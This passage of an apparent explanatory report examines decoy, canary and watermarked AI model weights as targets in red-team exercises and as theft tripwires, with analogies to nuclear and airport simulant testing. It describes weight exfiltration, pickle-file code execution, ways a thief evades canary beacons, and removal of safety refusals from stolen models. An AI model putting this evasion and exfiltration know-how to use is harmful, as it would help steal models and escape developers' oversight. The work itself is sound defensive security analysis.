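# Decoy and canary model weights as targets in security exercises

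## Why security testers would steal fake model weights

Decoy model weights are fake or low-value files that an AI developer presents as the contents of a valuable model. Canary model weights are similar files that raise an alert when someone opens, copies or runs them. A developer can leave such files in its own systems to catch a thief. It can also have authorised testers try to steal them in a security exercise. This lets the developer learn, without moving the real model, whether its defences would stop a theft. Defenders of computer networks have planted fake servers, passwords and documents for decades. Fake weights are a newer idea, and very little about their use is public.

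### Weights, checkpoints and the cost of losing them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model uses billions of them or more to produce each piece of output, and anyone who has the full set can run the model without its developer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually a set of large files. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and a finished model may be stored in several places at once, such as the servers that handle customer requests, backups, and the cluster where researchers study it.

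The weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. Total size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, so a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice and block. A model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, is so much smaller that an engineer could memorise it and leave the building with it.

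Theft is attractive because making the weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. Someone who already has the weights could generate a thousand tokens (fragments of words) for under half a cent. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, describes the consequences of theft in the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can monitor how customers use its model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can train those refusals away and run the stolen copy on machines the developer can't monitor.

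The developer also cannot cancel a stolen model the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Once copies have spread to strangers' disks, they stay there, and if the model can help someone do something terrible, releasing a better one a few months later does not remove that danger. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

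### How a red-team exercise works

Organisations can test their defences against a theft by staging one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry, *red team exercise*, that describes a simulated attack under realistic conditions to assess the security of a whole organisation. The attackers, or red team, are people (and now sometimes AI agents) whom the organisation has authorised to break in. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* calls the defenders the blue team. The exercise controllers, or white team, set the rules and judge the result. NIST's *White Team* describes them as either referees or, when the attack is unannounced, the few people who know about it beforehand and keep it within agreed limits.

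The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out detailed public rules for such tests on the live systems of banks and other firms. It adds two more parties: an outside company that studies which real attackers would target the bank and how, and a team at the public authority that oversees the test. The defenders aren't told in advance, and only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. Its members have access to the top of the incident-reporting chain, so they can stop a staged break-in from being reported to the police. The control team also sets at least one "flag" for each system in scope, which is an objective the red team must reach, such as access to confidential data.

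Nevo gives AI developers similar advice, but he would give the attackers more help. He told Rodriguez and Harris that one of the best things a developer can do is let a very talented team try to reach the weights and exfiltrate them (move them out of the developer's systems). No company can hire a team with the resources of a foreign state, so he would give the testers some of what a state could obtain. They might start with stolen credentials and a description of the defences. They might also hold a few "cards", each representing an unreported software flaw, and play one to get past an obstacle. If they succeed, the developer cannot dismiss the result by saying they had help. Nevo also wants testers to have an incentive to avoid detection, because a red team paid for getting in has little reason to hide.

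### The last steps of a theft

Choosing a flag is awkward when the target is model weights. The cautious rule is to end the exercise once the testers show that they could have read the checkpoint. This proves they got in, but it doesn't test the rest of the theft, which includes reading terabytes from storage, perhaps compressing them, and sending them out of the network before anyone reacts.

Some of the strongest proposed defences act at the point where data leaves the enclosure around the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap is meant to hold even when nobody detects the theft. A test that ends when the testers reach the checkpoint doesn't test the cap. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about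 such limits. Some held that a cap is very useful and costs little, others that it is ineffective and seriously disrupts ordinary work. An exercise that continued until the testers tried to move the weights out would give them evidence.

Letting the testers steal the real weights instead would cause the very loss the exercise is meant to prevent, by putting a full copy of the model on a contractor's storage, outside the systems that protect it. The ECB lists disclosure of data among the inherent risks of testing live systems and relies largely on contracts to manage it. Testers must meet security standards at least as strict as the bank's, and the contract must cover the destruction of data. That may be enough for a few account records, but it gives little assurance for weights, because nobody can prove that a second copy does not exist. Nevo's calculation about employees applies equally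 well to testers. If 50 people can read the weights and the developer is 98% sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third, assuming they act independently. Every contractor with a copy lowers that chance further.

A decoy checkpoint avoids the dilemma, at least in principle. The testers carry out every step of the theft, but the file they end up with is worth little or nothing. A developer could instead let them take a small part of the real checkpoint, or all of it encrypted, without the key. But a small part may not trigger an alarm that looks for large transfers, and an encrypted copy in outside hands leaves the developer relying on one key staying secret for as long as the weights matter.

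### Honeypots, honeytokens and other fakes

Security staff already use several kinds of fakes, and the names overlap in practice. A honeypot is a fake system that attracts attackers and records what they do. *WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), a work-in-progress paper on layered deception, discusses one example, GasPot, a program that imitates a fuel tank gauge. The NIST control reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* requires some isolation around such systems so that malicious code they attract cannot infect real ones. AI developers also use honeypots. *Context Bombs as defense against offensive AI* (2026), by the security company Tracebit, names Anthropic as one that does.

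A honeytoken is a fake piece of data whose use reveals an intruder. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) gives the example of a few false entries in an organisation's DNS records, which translate machine names into network addresses. Honest users have no reason to look those entries up, so a lookup raises an alert. Landsborough and colleagues recount an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by sending loan applicants to a private lender. The experimenters mixed in fake applications that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the experimenters detected every loan the students diverted.

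A canary file is a file used as a honeytoken, such as a PDF with a tempting name that contacts its owner's server when someone opens it. Landsborough and colleagues point out that the signal may never arrive if the thief opens the file on a machine with no network connection.

A decoy checkpoint is a fake or low-value checkpoint labeled as a valuable one. A developer might fill files of the right size and format with random numbers and label them as its next flagship model, or give that label to an old model it no longer minds losing.

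A watermark is a hidden signal in the weights that identifies a particular copy. If a developer puts different watermarks in the copies at its two data centres, it can trace a stolen copy that turns up later to the site it came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) treats watermarks as a forensic tool for tracing a model after an attack. A watermark does not make a checkpoint safe to lose, because the marked copy may be the real model in every respect that a thief cares about.

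### A tripwire and a substitute target

A fake checkpoint can serve as a tripwire for detecting real theft, or as a substitute target that authorised testers try to steal in place of the real weights. These uses call for nearly opposite properties, so one file is unlikely to suit both.

A tripwire should produce an obvious alert. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens, explains that a fake has no legitimate purpose, so any contact with it breaks the rules and the resulting alert leaves little room for doubt. By contrast, training jobs, customer-facing servers and researchers' programs routinely read real weights, so defenders have to pick out one bad read among many good ones. If the testers' target is a tripwire, the first touch sets off the alarm and the defenders respond. The exercise counts as a success, but nobody has learned whether the defenders would have noticed the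 same people reading the real file.

A substitute therefore needs the same storage, permissions, encryption and logging as the real weights, ideally some people or programs that routinely read it, and no alarm of its own. This makes it a poor tripwire, because a real thief who took it would set off only the alarms that the real weights would have set off, and there may be none.

Decoys for catching intruders and substitutes for testing security also belong in different places. Defenders can put tripwires anywhere an intruder might go, including places where no sensible developer would keep a model. They can also keep honeypots apart from operational systems, as the NIST control advises. But an exercise using a substitute with its own separate protections tests only those protections, not the ones around the real weights.

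In a security exercise, the defenders must not be able to tell the decoy from real weights. If the monitoring software lists the decoy as harmless, or an analyst recognises its name, the test is void, even if the numbers inside the file are convincing. Unlike a thief targeted by a tripwire, the testers usually don't need to be fooled, because they work under contract and the controllers can tell them which file to take. Their belief matters only in some cases, chiefly when the exercise is also supposed to show how an attacker finds the weights among other files, or when testers who suspect a fake would take less care to hide.

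A developer could try giving the fake weights a hidden signal that reaches only the exercise controllers. The controllers would then have a record of every copy, and the defenders would see exactly what they would have seen with the real weights. This works only if the signal leaves no trace in the traffic that the defenders watch.

### Three measures and a thin public record

How far a result on a decoy applies to the real weights depends on three properties. The first is believability, or how hard it is for an attacker to tell the decoy from the real thing. A small detail can expose a decoy. Landsborough and colleagues describe fake cloud-account keys from a popular honeytoken service that all contained the same string of characters, so anyone who knew the string could spot them. *PHANTOM* adds that a fake credential made from a template can be valid in form and still look wrong to a skilled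 attacker because it does not fit the organisation.

Path coverage is the share of routes to the real weights that an attempt on the decoy also tests. Suppose a thief could reach the weights through the training cluster, the customer-facing servers, the backups, a research tool or a stolen disk. A decoy that can be reached only through the first two has a path coverage of two in five. High coverage does not show that the weights are safe, because a thief needs only one route and even coverage of four in five leaves one untested. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security, and that effort spent against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

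A decoy has alert equivalence if stealing it would set off the same alerts as stealing the real weights. Missing alerts make the defences look worse than they are, and extra alerts make them look better. A difference in file size alone can break this equivalence. If outgoing data were capped at one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about 23 days to copy out, and a two-gigabyte decoy about 33 minutes. Testers who stole the decoy undetected would have shown very little about whether they could steal the real weights, because the defenders would have had more than three weeks to notice that theft.

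A decoy can do well on one measure and badly on another. A flawless imitation on an isolated server is highly believable but has almost no path coverage. A file of random numbers in the real storage system may have good coverage and the right alerts, but anyone who tries to run it will realize it is fake.

Nobody seems to have published a figure on any of the three for decoy weights. Developers report using honeypots and red teams, but no known public account describes testers going after decoy weights. The closest precedents are general requirements for exfiltration testing. RAND's fourth security level, the second highest of five, includes both automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate weights. Thiergart and colleagues include a NIST control that requires organisations to run exfiltration tests at intervals they choose. Their draft does not mention decoy weights or specify what testers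 should take, but it covers only measures that need years of preparation, so little can be inferred from the omission.

Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about decoys, since a thief who has read about them will look for them. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody runs such exercises. But because of that lack, most experimental evidence on whether decoys work comes from fake servers, passwords and documents, and each finding needs a further argument before it can be applied to a checkpoint of several terabytes.

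## Stand-in materials in nuclear and airport security tests

Border posts, nuclear plants and airports have used stand-ins in security tests for decades, because a test with plutonium or live explosive could cause the harm that the defences exist to prevent. Which properties of the dangerous item a stand-in must copy depends on what the detector measures.

### Test sources for radiation monitors

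A radiation portal monitor is a large fixed detector that screens the people, vehicles and cargo passing through it. Nuclear plants use walk-through monitors to catch employees leaving with stolen material. The radioactive materials of greatest concern all emit gamma rays, but only a few, including plutonium, emit neutrons, according to *Border Security* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. A test source that emits only gamma rays therefore can't show whether a monitor would detect plutonium's neutrons.

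ASTM (2005), a standards organisation's guide to testing hand-held monitors, warns that no other radioactive materials, alone or together, duplicate the emissions of uranium or plutonium. Testers choose a substitute to suit the check. For daily or weekly checks, ASTM (1999) allows caesium-137, which plants already keep for calibration, and gas lantern mantles containing thorium. These show only that the monitor is working and responds to radiation. If the test has to resemble one with plutonium, the guide suggests barium-133, whose gamma rays have a similar spread of energies.

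The strength of the source has to match too, and it falls over time. Cobalt-57, another common test source, loses half its radioactivity in about 272 days, so after a year only 39% is left, compared with 94% for barium-133. A technician who forgets to correct for this may think the monitor is faulty when the source has weakened. Shielding also affects the match, because a solid lump of uranium absorbs much of the radiation from its own interior and a smuggler can wrap it in lead. Lead absorbs more of uranium's lower-energy gamma rays than of barium's, so a barium source that matches bare uranium will be too easy to detect once both are wrapped.

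Even a stand-in that closely matches the real material tests only one way of carrying it. ASTM (1999) defines a monitor's sensitivity as the mass it detects at least half the time when someone carries that mass through in a specified way. A monitor can meet that standard and still miss nearly half of the attempts to carry that mass through, and a thief may carry the material differently. ASTM (1997), the guide for testing pedestrian monitors inside plants, also allows alternative test sources, so the same limits apply to tests of insider theft.

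### The GAO border test

In 2005 GAO tested what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. One of its investigators telephoned a supplier, posed as an employee of a fictitious company and bought a small amount of a common industrial radioactive source. The supplier did not have to check whether the buyer had a legitimate use for it. GAO staff then used ordinary software and examples they found on the internet to forge a bill of lading and two documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of radioactive materials.

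On December 14, 2005, two teams drove to border crossings, one from Canada and one from Mexico, each with two containers of radioactive material in the trunk. The radiation set off the monitors at both crossings. Inspectors pulled the cars aside, scanned them with hand-held devices and confirmed what they were carrying. They then looked at the teams' forged papers, did not question them, and let both teams into the country. A test that stopped at the alarm would have recorded a success, because the detectors worked both times, even though the border as a whole failed to stop either team.

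The test was small and narrow. The teams carried only gamma sources and told the inspectors that they had them, so it did not test whether inspectors could detect hidden or shielded material. The NRC also disputed GAO's claim that the material was enough for two dirty bombs (conventional explosives that scatter radioactive material), saying that its own threshold for concern was much higher, but GAO stood by its figure. Two crossings with a small load can't show whether a larger one would have made the inspectors more careful. The weakness in the paperwork was real in either case, and customs officials agreed to look for a way to verify NRC documents.

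Customs also had an office that ran its own covert tests. GAO later found that the office had issued three reports on its operations at ports of entry since 2007, although it had planned to issue one every year.

### Explosive simulants

The X-ray scanners that check hold baggage estimate two main properties of each object, its density and its effective atomic number. The latter is the atomic number of an imaginary single element that would absorb X-rays as the object does. An explosive simulant is a harmless material with the same two values as a real explosive. In *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019) used more than 900 scans of over 40 real explosives to develop simulants. They mixed rubber with mineral powders until the density was within 1% of the target and the effective atomic number within 2%.

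They tested six of these simulants on nine scanner models and concluded that the simulants raise an alarm almost 100% of the time, but their counts add up to 893 alarms in 945 trials, or about 94%. Five of the simulants set off alarms in 98% of trials. The sixth did so in only 78%. Four scanners detected it every time, while one detected it in only 3 of 20 trials.

The score may be low because the scanner calculates density and effective atomic number differently from the one Vahčič and colleagues used to match the simulant. They cite a paper that found at least 11 definitions of effective atomic number, and manufacturers keep their own versions secret. Scanners also weight the two properties differently. *Explosive simulants for testing explosive detection systems*, a 1999 US patent by Kury and Anderson, mentions one commercial model for which density is critical and another that relies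 on effective atomic number. Alternatively, the scanner might miss the real explosive just as often, which would mean that the simulant is accurate and the scanner is poor.

Testers can confirm that a simulant is valid only by comparing it with the real explosive in the same scanner. *Simulants for Chemical and Explosive Threats*, by Lawrence and Van Houten, describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory does this. The laboratory runs the simulant and the explosive through the detector side by side, in every relevant orientation, enough times to compare the rates of detection and false alarm with statistical confidence. It counts the firmware and detection software as part of the detector, so a software update could make a validated simulant invalid.

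A simulant that matches an explosive's density and atomic number can still fail on another property. MTEC's *Methodologies to produce simulants of textured threat compounds*, which describes a more recent invention, notes that conventional simulants matched the average X-ray properties of explosives but not their uneven internal texture. A newer scanner that examines texture might not detect such a simulant. Trace detectors test the residue that a swab picks up from a surface. Harmless rubber has no explosive residue, so Vahčič and colleagues mixed 1% real explosive into three of their simulants and tried them on five trace detectors. The detectors found the explosive RDX in all 30 trials and PETN in 25. They found EGDN, a liquid that they normally detect every time, in only 6, because it had mixed badly with the rubber.

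A stand-in is therefore valid only for a given detector and the property it measures, called the signature. In *Simulants*, slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Martz and Crawford say that makers may need to design a simulant for each scanner, and may struggle to make one for a machine that combines X-rays with neutrons. They advise against using simulants to certify scanners, and note that nobody in the United States did so. Simulants are more useful where real explosives are impractical, such as in working airports. *Simulant Verification and Validation* (Klueg and Masters, 2017), written for the US government's Transportation Security Laboratory, lists red-team tests among the uses of simulants.

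### Threat Image Projection and rare targets

Threat Image Projection tests airport X-ray screeners without a physical stand-in. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the threat, the software reveals that it was fake and records a hit. If the screener clears the bag, the software records a miss. Airports can collect these results on every shift, but the results don't show whether the scanner would have produced as clear a picture of a real bomb, or whether a colleague who opened the bag would have found it.

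The fakes also change how well screeners perform, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Real bombs in luggage are far rarer than that. The volunteers were not professional screeners, but Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners too.

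Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, attributed the misses to volunteers deciding more readily that nothing was there. The volunteers had not become worse at telling a tool from other objects. Several attempts to correct the problem failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep performing better when targets became rare again.

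Threat Image Projection software adds fake threats to the X-ray images of bags during screeners' normal work. If it adds a fake to one bag in 50, it measures the hit rate when about 2% of bags appear to contain a threat. That rate may still be a fair estimate for real threats that resemble the fakes, since screeners don't know which are which. But if the airport switches the software off, the old hit rate will probably be too high, because screeners will see threats much less often.

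### Covert tests at US airports

In a covert test, undercover investigators try to take simulated weapons or explosives through an ordinary checkpoint. The best-known result is from 2015, when investigators for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got through in 95% of attempts. The inspector general, John Roth, told a congressional committee that the tests were meant to assess the whole system and that technology, procedures and people had all failed (*TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015*, 2015). The percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the failures, so it is little help in deciding what to fix.

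Later public reports give less detail. DHS OIG (2017), from the same inspector general's office, again found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures, but the detailed results are classified or restricted. GAO (2019) also left the results of covert tests out of its public report. It did find that, as of September 2018, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had not formally resolved nine weaknesses that such tests had revealed. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) recounts this finding.

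The latest official findings come from a red-team audit that the inspector general issued in November 2025. Most of the audit is secret, but part of it concerns a July 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that many full-body scanners at checkpoints could not screen shoes effectively. According to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, a statement from US Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, the inspector general found that the policy had "created a new security vulnerability in the system".

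CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS limited access to a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Kristi Noem, then the head of DHS, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. The secrecy kept the results from the people who would have had to act on them, and it left the 95% figure, now 11 years old, as the best-known public number. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation whom Rahmanan interviewed, cautions against judging today's checkpoints by old findings and wants newer tests.

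### Applying the rule to model weights

A decoy checkpoint can match some signatures better than any physical simulant can. A developer can give it exactly the same size, format and permissions as the real weights, while a chemist can match the real material's density only to within 1%. An alarm that only counts the bytes leaving the network would respond identically to both files if the testers sent them out in the same way.

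The contents of a decoy checkpoint are harder to match than its size. Explosive simulants are possible because the density that sets off a scanner is separate from the chemistry that makes an explosive dangerous. The size of a weights file is also separate from the danger, but the numbers inside are what a thief wants. A program that searches outgoing data for known pieces of the real checkpoint would miss a decoy filled with other numbers, just as a trace detector does not respond to clean rubber. The developer could add a few real pieces to the decoy, but would then have to check that the program finds them.

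Compression matters here much as shielding does in a radiation test. A thief can usually compress trained weights in a common 16-bit format by about 30% without losing data, but random bytes do not compress at all. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, compression would cut the theft of a two-terabyte checkpoint from 23 days to about 16. A test with a random decoy of the same size would still take 23 days, giving defenders about a week longer to notice than they would have in a real theft. Filling the decoy with numbers that have the same statistical distribution as the real weights would remove most of this difference.

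Some digital tests are like holding a lantern mantle up to a radiation monitor. Antivirus programs, for example, report the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character file, as if it were a virus. This shows that the program is running, but not that it would catch a new virus. Similarly, a small file named after a secret model could test a rule that looks for that name, but would show little about anything else.

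Developers could also adopt the side-by-side comparison. With permission, they could copy the real weights and the decoy between two internal servers and compare the logs and alerts. The real weights would stay inside the protected network, so the test would not cover the controls at its boundary unless developers duplicated those controls inside the network. They would also have to repeat the comparison whenever a detection rule changed, which may happen far more often than an airport updates a scanner.

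The prevalence effect probably applies wherever a person decides whether an alert is serious. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, found that volunteers caught a smaller share of malicious emails when such emails were rarer. Security analysts may behave similarly, though reviewing alerts about large file transfers is a different task from reading email. If a developer stages twenty decoy thefts in a month and then none for a year, the detection rate from that month is likely to overstate how alert the analysts will be during the following year.

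## NVIDIA's canary model files

A canary model file contains a few lines of code that raise an alarm when someone loads the model. Simulants and test sources are passive, so only the detector under test can raise an alarm. NVIDIA's AI Red Team published the canary method in July 2024 in *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*. According to the team, defenders at the time monitored AI models the same way they monitored other sensitive data. James Ruiz, a cadet at the US Military Academy, helped build the prototype.

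### From hostname to alert

The defender first registers a hostname in DNS. NVIDIA used Thinkst, a company that sells canaries and generates a new hostname for each one. Nothing else uses that hostname, so a lookup almost certainly means someone has run the code. The defender also gives Thinkst a note of where the file will be, to identify the canary if it is triggered.

Next, the defender copies a model file and adds code that looks up the hostname, a signal known as a beacon. NVIDIA published sample code for registering the hostname. It left the function that adds the beacon as an empty placeholder but showed some of the bytes that change. The original file is a 474-byte model from scikit-learn, a library for fairly simple statistical models. The altered file has an added call to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code. The model still works, so a thief who loads it has no obvious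 sign that anything else happened.

The defender then puts the file where authorised users are unlikely to go. NVIDIA's sample code uploads it to a storage bucket as `super_secret_model.pkl`. When someone loads the file, possibly months later, the code inside it looks up the hostname, the query reaches Thinkst's servers, and Thinkst alerts the defender.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

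The method depends on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Most of the instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but one can import almost any Python function by name and another can call it (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025).

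Legitimate models saved with pickle need to call functions when they load. For example, a model file might call a function that reads the weights from a second file and arranges them in an array. But pickle does not restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name `os.system`, which runs commands on the computer. Programmers have known about this danger since at least 2011.

A canary model file uses the same attack against a thief. The attack can also work on large systems. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki writes in *BC-Breaking Change* that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, disrupted training on a large cluster by hiding malicious code in checkpoints.

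### What can silence the beacon

The beacon sends a signal only if the thief loads the file in software that runs the embedded code, on a machine whose DNS queries can reach the internet. It sends nothing if the thief sells or stores the checkpoint without loading it, or extracts the weights with a program that ignores the loading instructions.

A beacon does not work in every file format. Safetensors, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the values of the weights and has no instructions that could call a function. NVIDIA prefers it to pickle. If a developer keeps its real weights in safetensors, a thief may notice that a pickle canary is in a different format.

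Pickle also seems to be falling out of use for new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one includes older repositories, and neither covers developers' private checkpoints. Still, a pickle file labelled as a developer's newest model would probably look odd. A defender could pass it off as a leftover, since people who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version. But a thief who found both could load the safetensors version instead.

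Even a thief who takes the pickle file may not set off the beacon. PyTorch, the main software library for building AI models, changed the default setting of its loading function in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). The function now permits only a short list of operations, enough to rebuild ordinary weights. If a file tries to import `exec`, loading stops with an error and the beacon doesn't run. The error message is meant to help users permit whatever the function blocked, so the thief would probably learn from it that the file had tried to run code.

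Some users have reason to turn the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted function would reject. Flair, a text analysis library, turns the restriction off so that its models will load, so a canary disguised as a flair model could still work. One disguised as an ordinary large language model would be less convincing, because PyTorch's developers expect plain weights to load without trouble. The change does not affect scikit-learn files like the one in NVIDIA's example, but nobody stores large language models in that format.

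In January 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described how a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code despite the restriction. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. A defender could in theory build a beacon on such a flaw, but it would work only on thieves with outdated software.

A thief can also check the file before loading it. Scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and report any that look dangerous, but they often flag harmless files. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues tested three scanners in *Beyond F1* (2026), using files they built for the test. ModelAudit flagged all 70 groups of malicious files but also 60 of the 65 harmless groups, so a thief would learn very little from its warning. ModelScan made no mistakes when it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only about half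 of the groups.

Newer scanners may do better. DITTO, which Qin and colleagues built, examines how a file uses each function as well as which functions it imports. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Neither team reports testing a canary, but DITTO would probably catch one because a canary uses the same technique as the malicious files.

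A defender could try to hide the beacon, as malware authors do. Python keeps a table of numbered shortcuts to functions, and Qin and colleagues found that a pickle file can alter this table while it loads, so that a harmless-looking number leads to `os.system`. ModelScan missed every file that used the trick, though DITTO caught them. Even if a scanner misses the beacon, a thief could find and remove it with Fickling, a tool mentioned in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) for inspecting and altering pickle-based models. This would leave the weights unharmed because the beacon, unlike a watermark, is in the loading instructions rather than the weights.

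The beacon also can't reach the defender from a machine with no network connection. DNS helps a little, because some networks that block direct connections to the internet still forward DNS queries. But anyone who steals a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to try it first on an isolated machine. A thief who stays online can instead block the beacon's domain. Landsborough and colleagues cite researchers who recognised Thinkst's PDF canaries by the domain canarytokens.net, which they found in network traffic and in a disguised link inside the file. Thinkst lets defenders use a custom domain to avoid this.

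Up-to-date software, a scan and an isolated machine are sensible precautions for anyone who loads a file from a stranger, so a professional thief may take them and defeat the beacon without suspecting it exists. The method is more likely to catch a careless insider or an opportunist.

### Alerts that fire earlier

The beacon fires when someone loads the model, which is usually the last step in a theft. If a thief spends three weeks copying a checkpoint out of the network before loading it, the developer gets the alert only after the loss. The beacon can fire sooner if an insider tries the model on the company's own machines. Other alerts don't depend on loading.

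| Alert | Listing | Reading | Copying | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage access log | Yes, if the defender logs listings | Yes | Yes, because copying requires reading | No |
| Monitor of outgoing data | No | No | Yes, once enough data leaves the network | No |
| Fake cloud credentials beside the checkpoint | No | No | No | When the thief tries the credentials |
| Beacon in the checkpoint | No | No | No | When the thief loads the checkpoint |

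Cloud storage services can log requests to list or read files, though the customer may have to turn this on. An alert on read requests works for any file format and can trigger even if an intruder reads only the first few kilobytes of a file to identify it. The defender still has to make sure someone receives the alert.

False alarms are the main drawback. Backup programs and virus scanners read files all the time, so the defender has to exclude them from the alerts, and a thief who takes over the backup program's account can then read the decoy unnoticed. *Deep Down the Rabbit Hole* (Reti, Fraunholz and colleagues, 2021) similarly reports that defenders can monitor access to a decoy document but not to the table where a computer stores its neighbours' network addresses, because legitimate programs read that table too often. The beacon avoids most of these false alarms because backup programs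 copy a model without loading it.

Reti and colleagues also propose decoys that lead an intruder to other decoys. For example, a text file next to the checkpoint could contain fake cloud credentials, and the cloud service would record any attempt to use them. If the thief tried them while the checkpoint was still copying, the defenders would have time to cut the connection.

On April 26, 2025, a fake credential exposed a real intruder at Grafana Labs, a software company with thousands of canaries in its code and infrastructure. According to the company's *Grafana security update* (2025), a recently enabled automation in its code repositories had given an unauthorised user access to a limited number of tokens, which are credentials that programs use. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how the alert worked. The company had hidden fake keys for Amazon's cloud among the real secrets. The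 intruder copied the secrets out and ran TruffleHog, a tool that tests whether keys work, and the test immediately set off the canary. TruffleHog recognises the free version of these fake keys without testing them, so the free version would not have set off an alert.

Even this alert came after the secrets had been stolen. Grafana Labs could invalidate the stolen tokens, but a developer cannot do the same with stolen weights. A thief who already has access to the checkpoint also may not need more credentials, and so may never try the fake ones.

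### A modest tripwire and a poor exercise target

As a tripwire, a canary model is most useful where the developer has no logs. If someone steals a backup disk, or an employee passes a copy to a friend, the storage system won't record what happens next. The beacon may still fire, and the note attached to its hostname will then show where the copy came from. A beacon is easy to add, but it can't replace an alert that fires when someone reads the file, because the beacon has to run on a machine the thief controls.

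There seems to be no public report of a canary model catching a thief. NVIDIA's post describes only a hypothetical detection, and the only comment in the discussion thread NVIDIA opened is the team's own invitation to suggest other ideas. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists the post under July 11, 2024, and none of the later titles there, up to July 2026, mentions model canaries.

In related work, Hussein and Samy (2026), of the security company IOActive, propose canaries for source code because a company can't see whether someone has given its stolen code to a cloud AI service for analysis. *PHANTOM*'s review of earlier honeytokens covers fake accounts, files, database records and credentials, but does not mention models.

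A canary model makes a poor target for a security exercise because testers may reach the out-of-the-way place that NVIDIA recommends for it without using any of the routes to the real weights. Some of those routes don't involve opening a stored file. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies the risk that an attacker who controls a server running the model could smuggle out its weights.

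The canary also does not produce the same alerts as real model weights. The beacon sends its own alert, and the developer's scanners may report the file as malware before the testers have accessed it.

Sending the beacon's alert only to the exercise controllers would not help much. If the testers loaded the file inside the developer's network, the beacon's query would normally pass through the developer's DNS servers, where the defenders might notice it. Even if the testers loaded it elsewhere, the controllers would learn only that the testers had loaded the file, which the testers could have told them.

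## Watermarked checkpoints that identify a stolen copy

Unlike NVIDIA's beacon, a watermark is part of the weights, so it remains when a thief converts the file to another format or runs it on an isolated machine. But it sends no signal, so the developer has to get hold of the stolen model, read the mark and look up which copy carried it.

### How the mark gets into the weights

Brown and colleagues' forensic watermark starts with a 128-bit payload that records a time and a place, such as a data centre or server. The time is a Unix timestamp, a count of seconds since 1970, which currently needs only 31 bits and leaves 97 bits for the place.

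An error-correcting code then adds redundant bits so a decoder can repair some misread bits. Brown and colleagues pad the payload with zeros to 447 bits, encode it as 511 bits with a BCH code (a standard type), and add more zeros to reach 640.

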